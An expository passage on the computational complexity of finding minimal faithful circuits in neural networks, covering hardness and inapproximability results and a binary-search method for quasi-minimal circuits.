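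If adding parts can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, removing parts one at a time while keeping the circuit faithful always ends with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful one. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds for certain combinations of their guarantees. It also lets them set a lower limit on circuit size by finding sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each such set, so if no two of five such sets share a part, every faithful circuit has at least five parts. In some runs, the circuit they found was as small as this limit allowed.

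### How hard it is to find a circuit

In general, there is no known efficient way to find the smallest circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that it is NP-hard to find a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the full MLP on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since one only has to run it, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

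Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate may require going through all the inputs. Some of the questions Adolfi and colleagues consider are hard for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that contains problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, some condition holds?". Many questions remain hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit has to be small.

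Accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Adolfi and colleagues show that, for many of these questions, no efficient method can guarantee a result that is within a fixed number of parts of the best one, within a fixed factor of it, or even correct with high probability. These results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory, such as that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

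A more modest and feasible aim is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is one that works and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. We can find one by putting the parts in any order and testing the circuit made of the first half. If it works, we try fewer parts, and if not, we try more. Repeated halving finds a point where adding one part turns a failing circuit into a working one. For a network with 1,000 parts, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of parts that it doesn't need, and each test takes little computation only if the circuit has to work on a few inputs rather than on all of them.

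The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest circuit also involves an NP-complete problem, but standard solvers often handle it well in practice. In some theoretical cases, however, inspecting a network's weights cannot rule out hidden behaviour.
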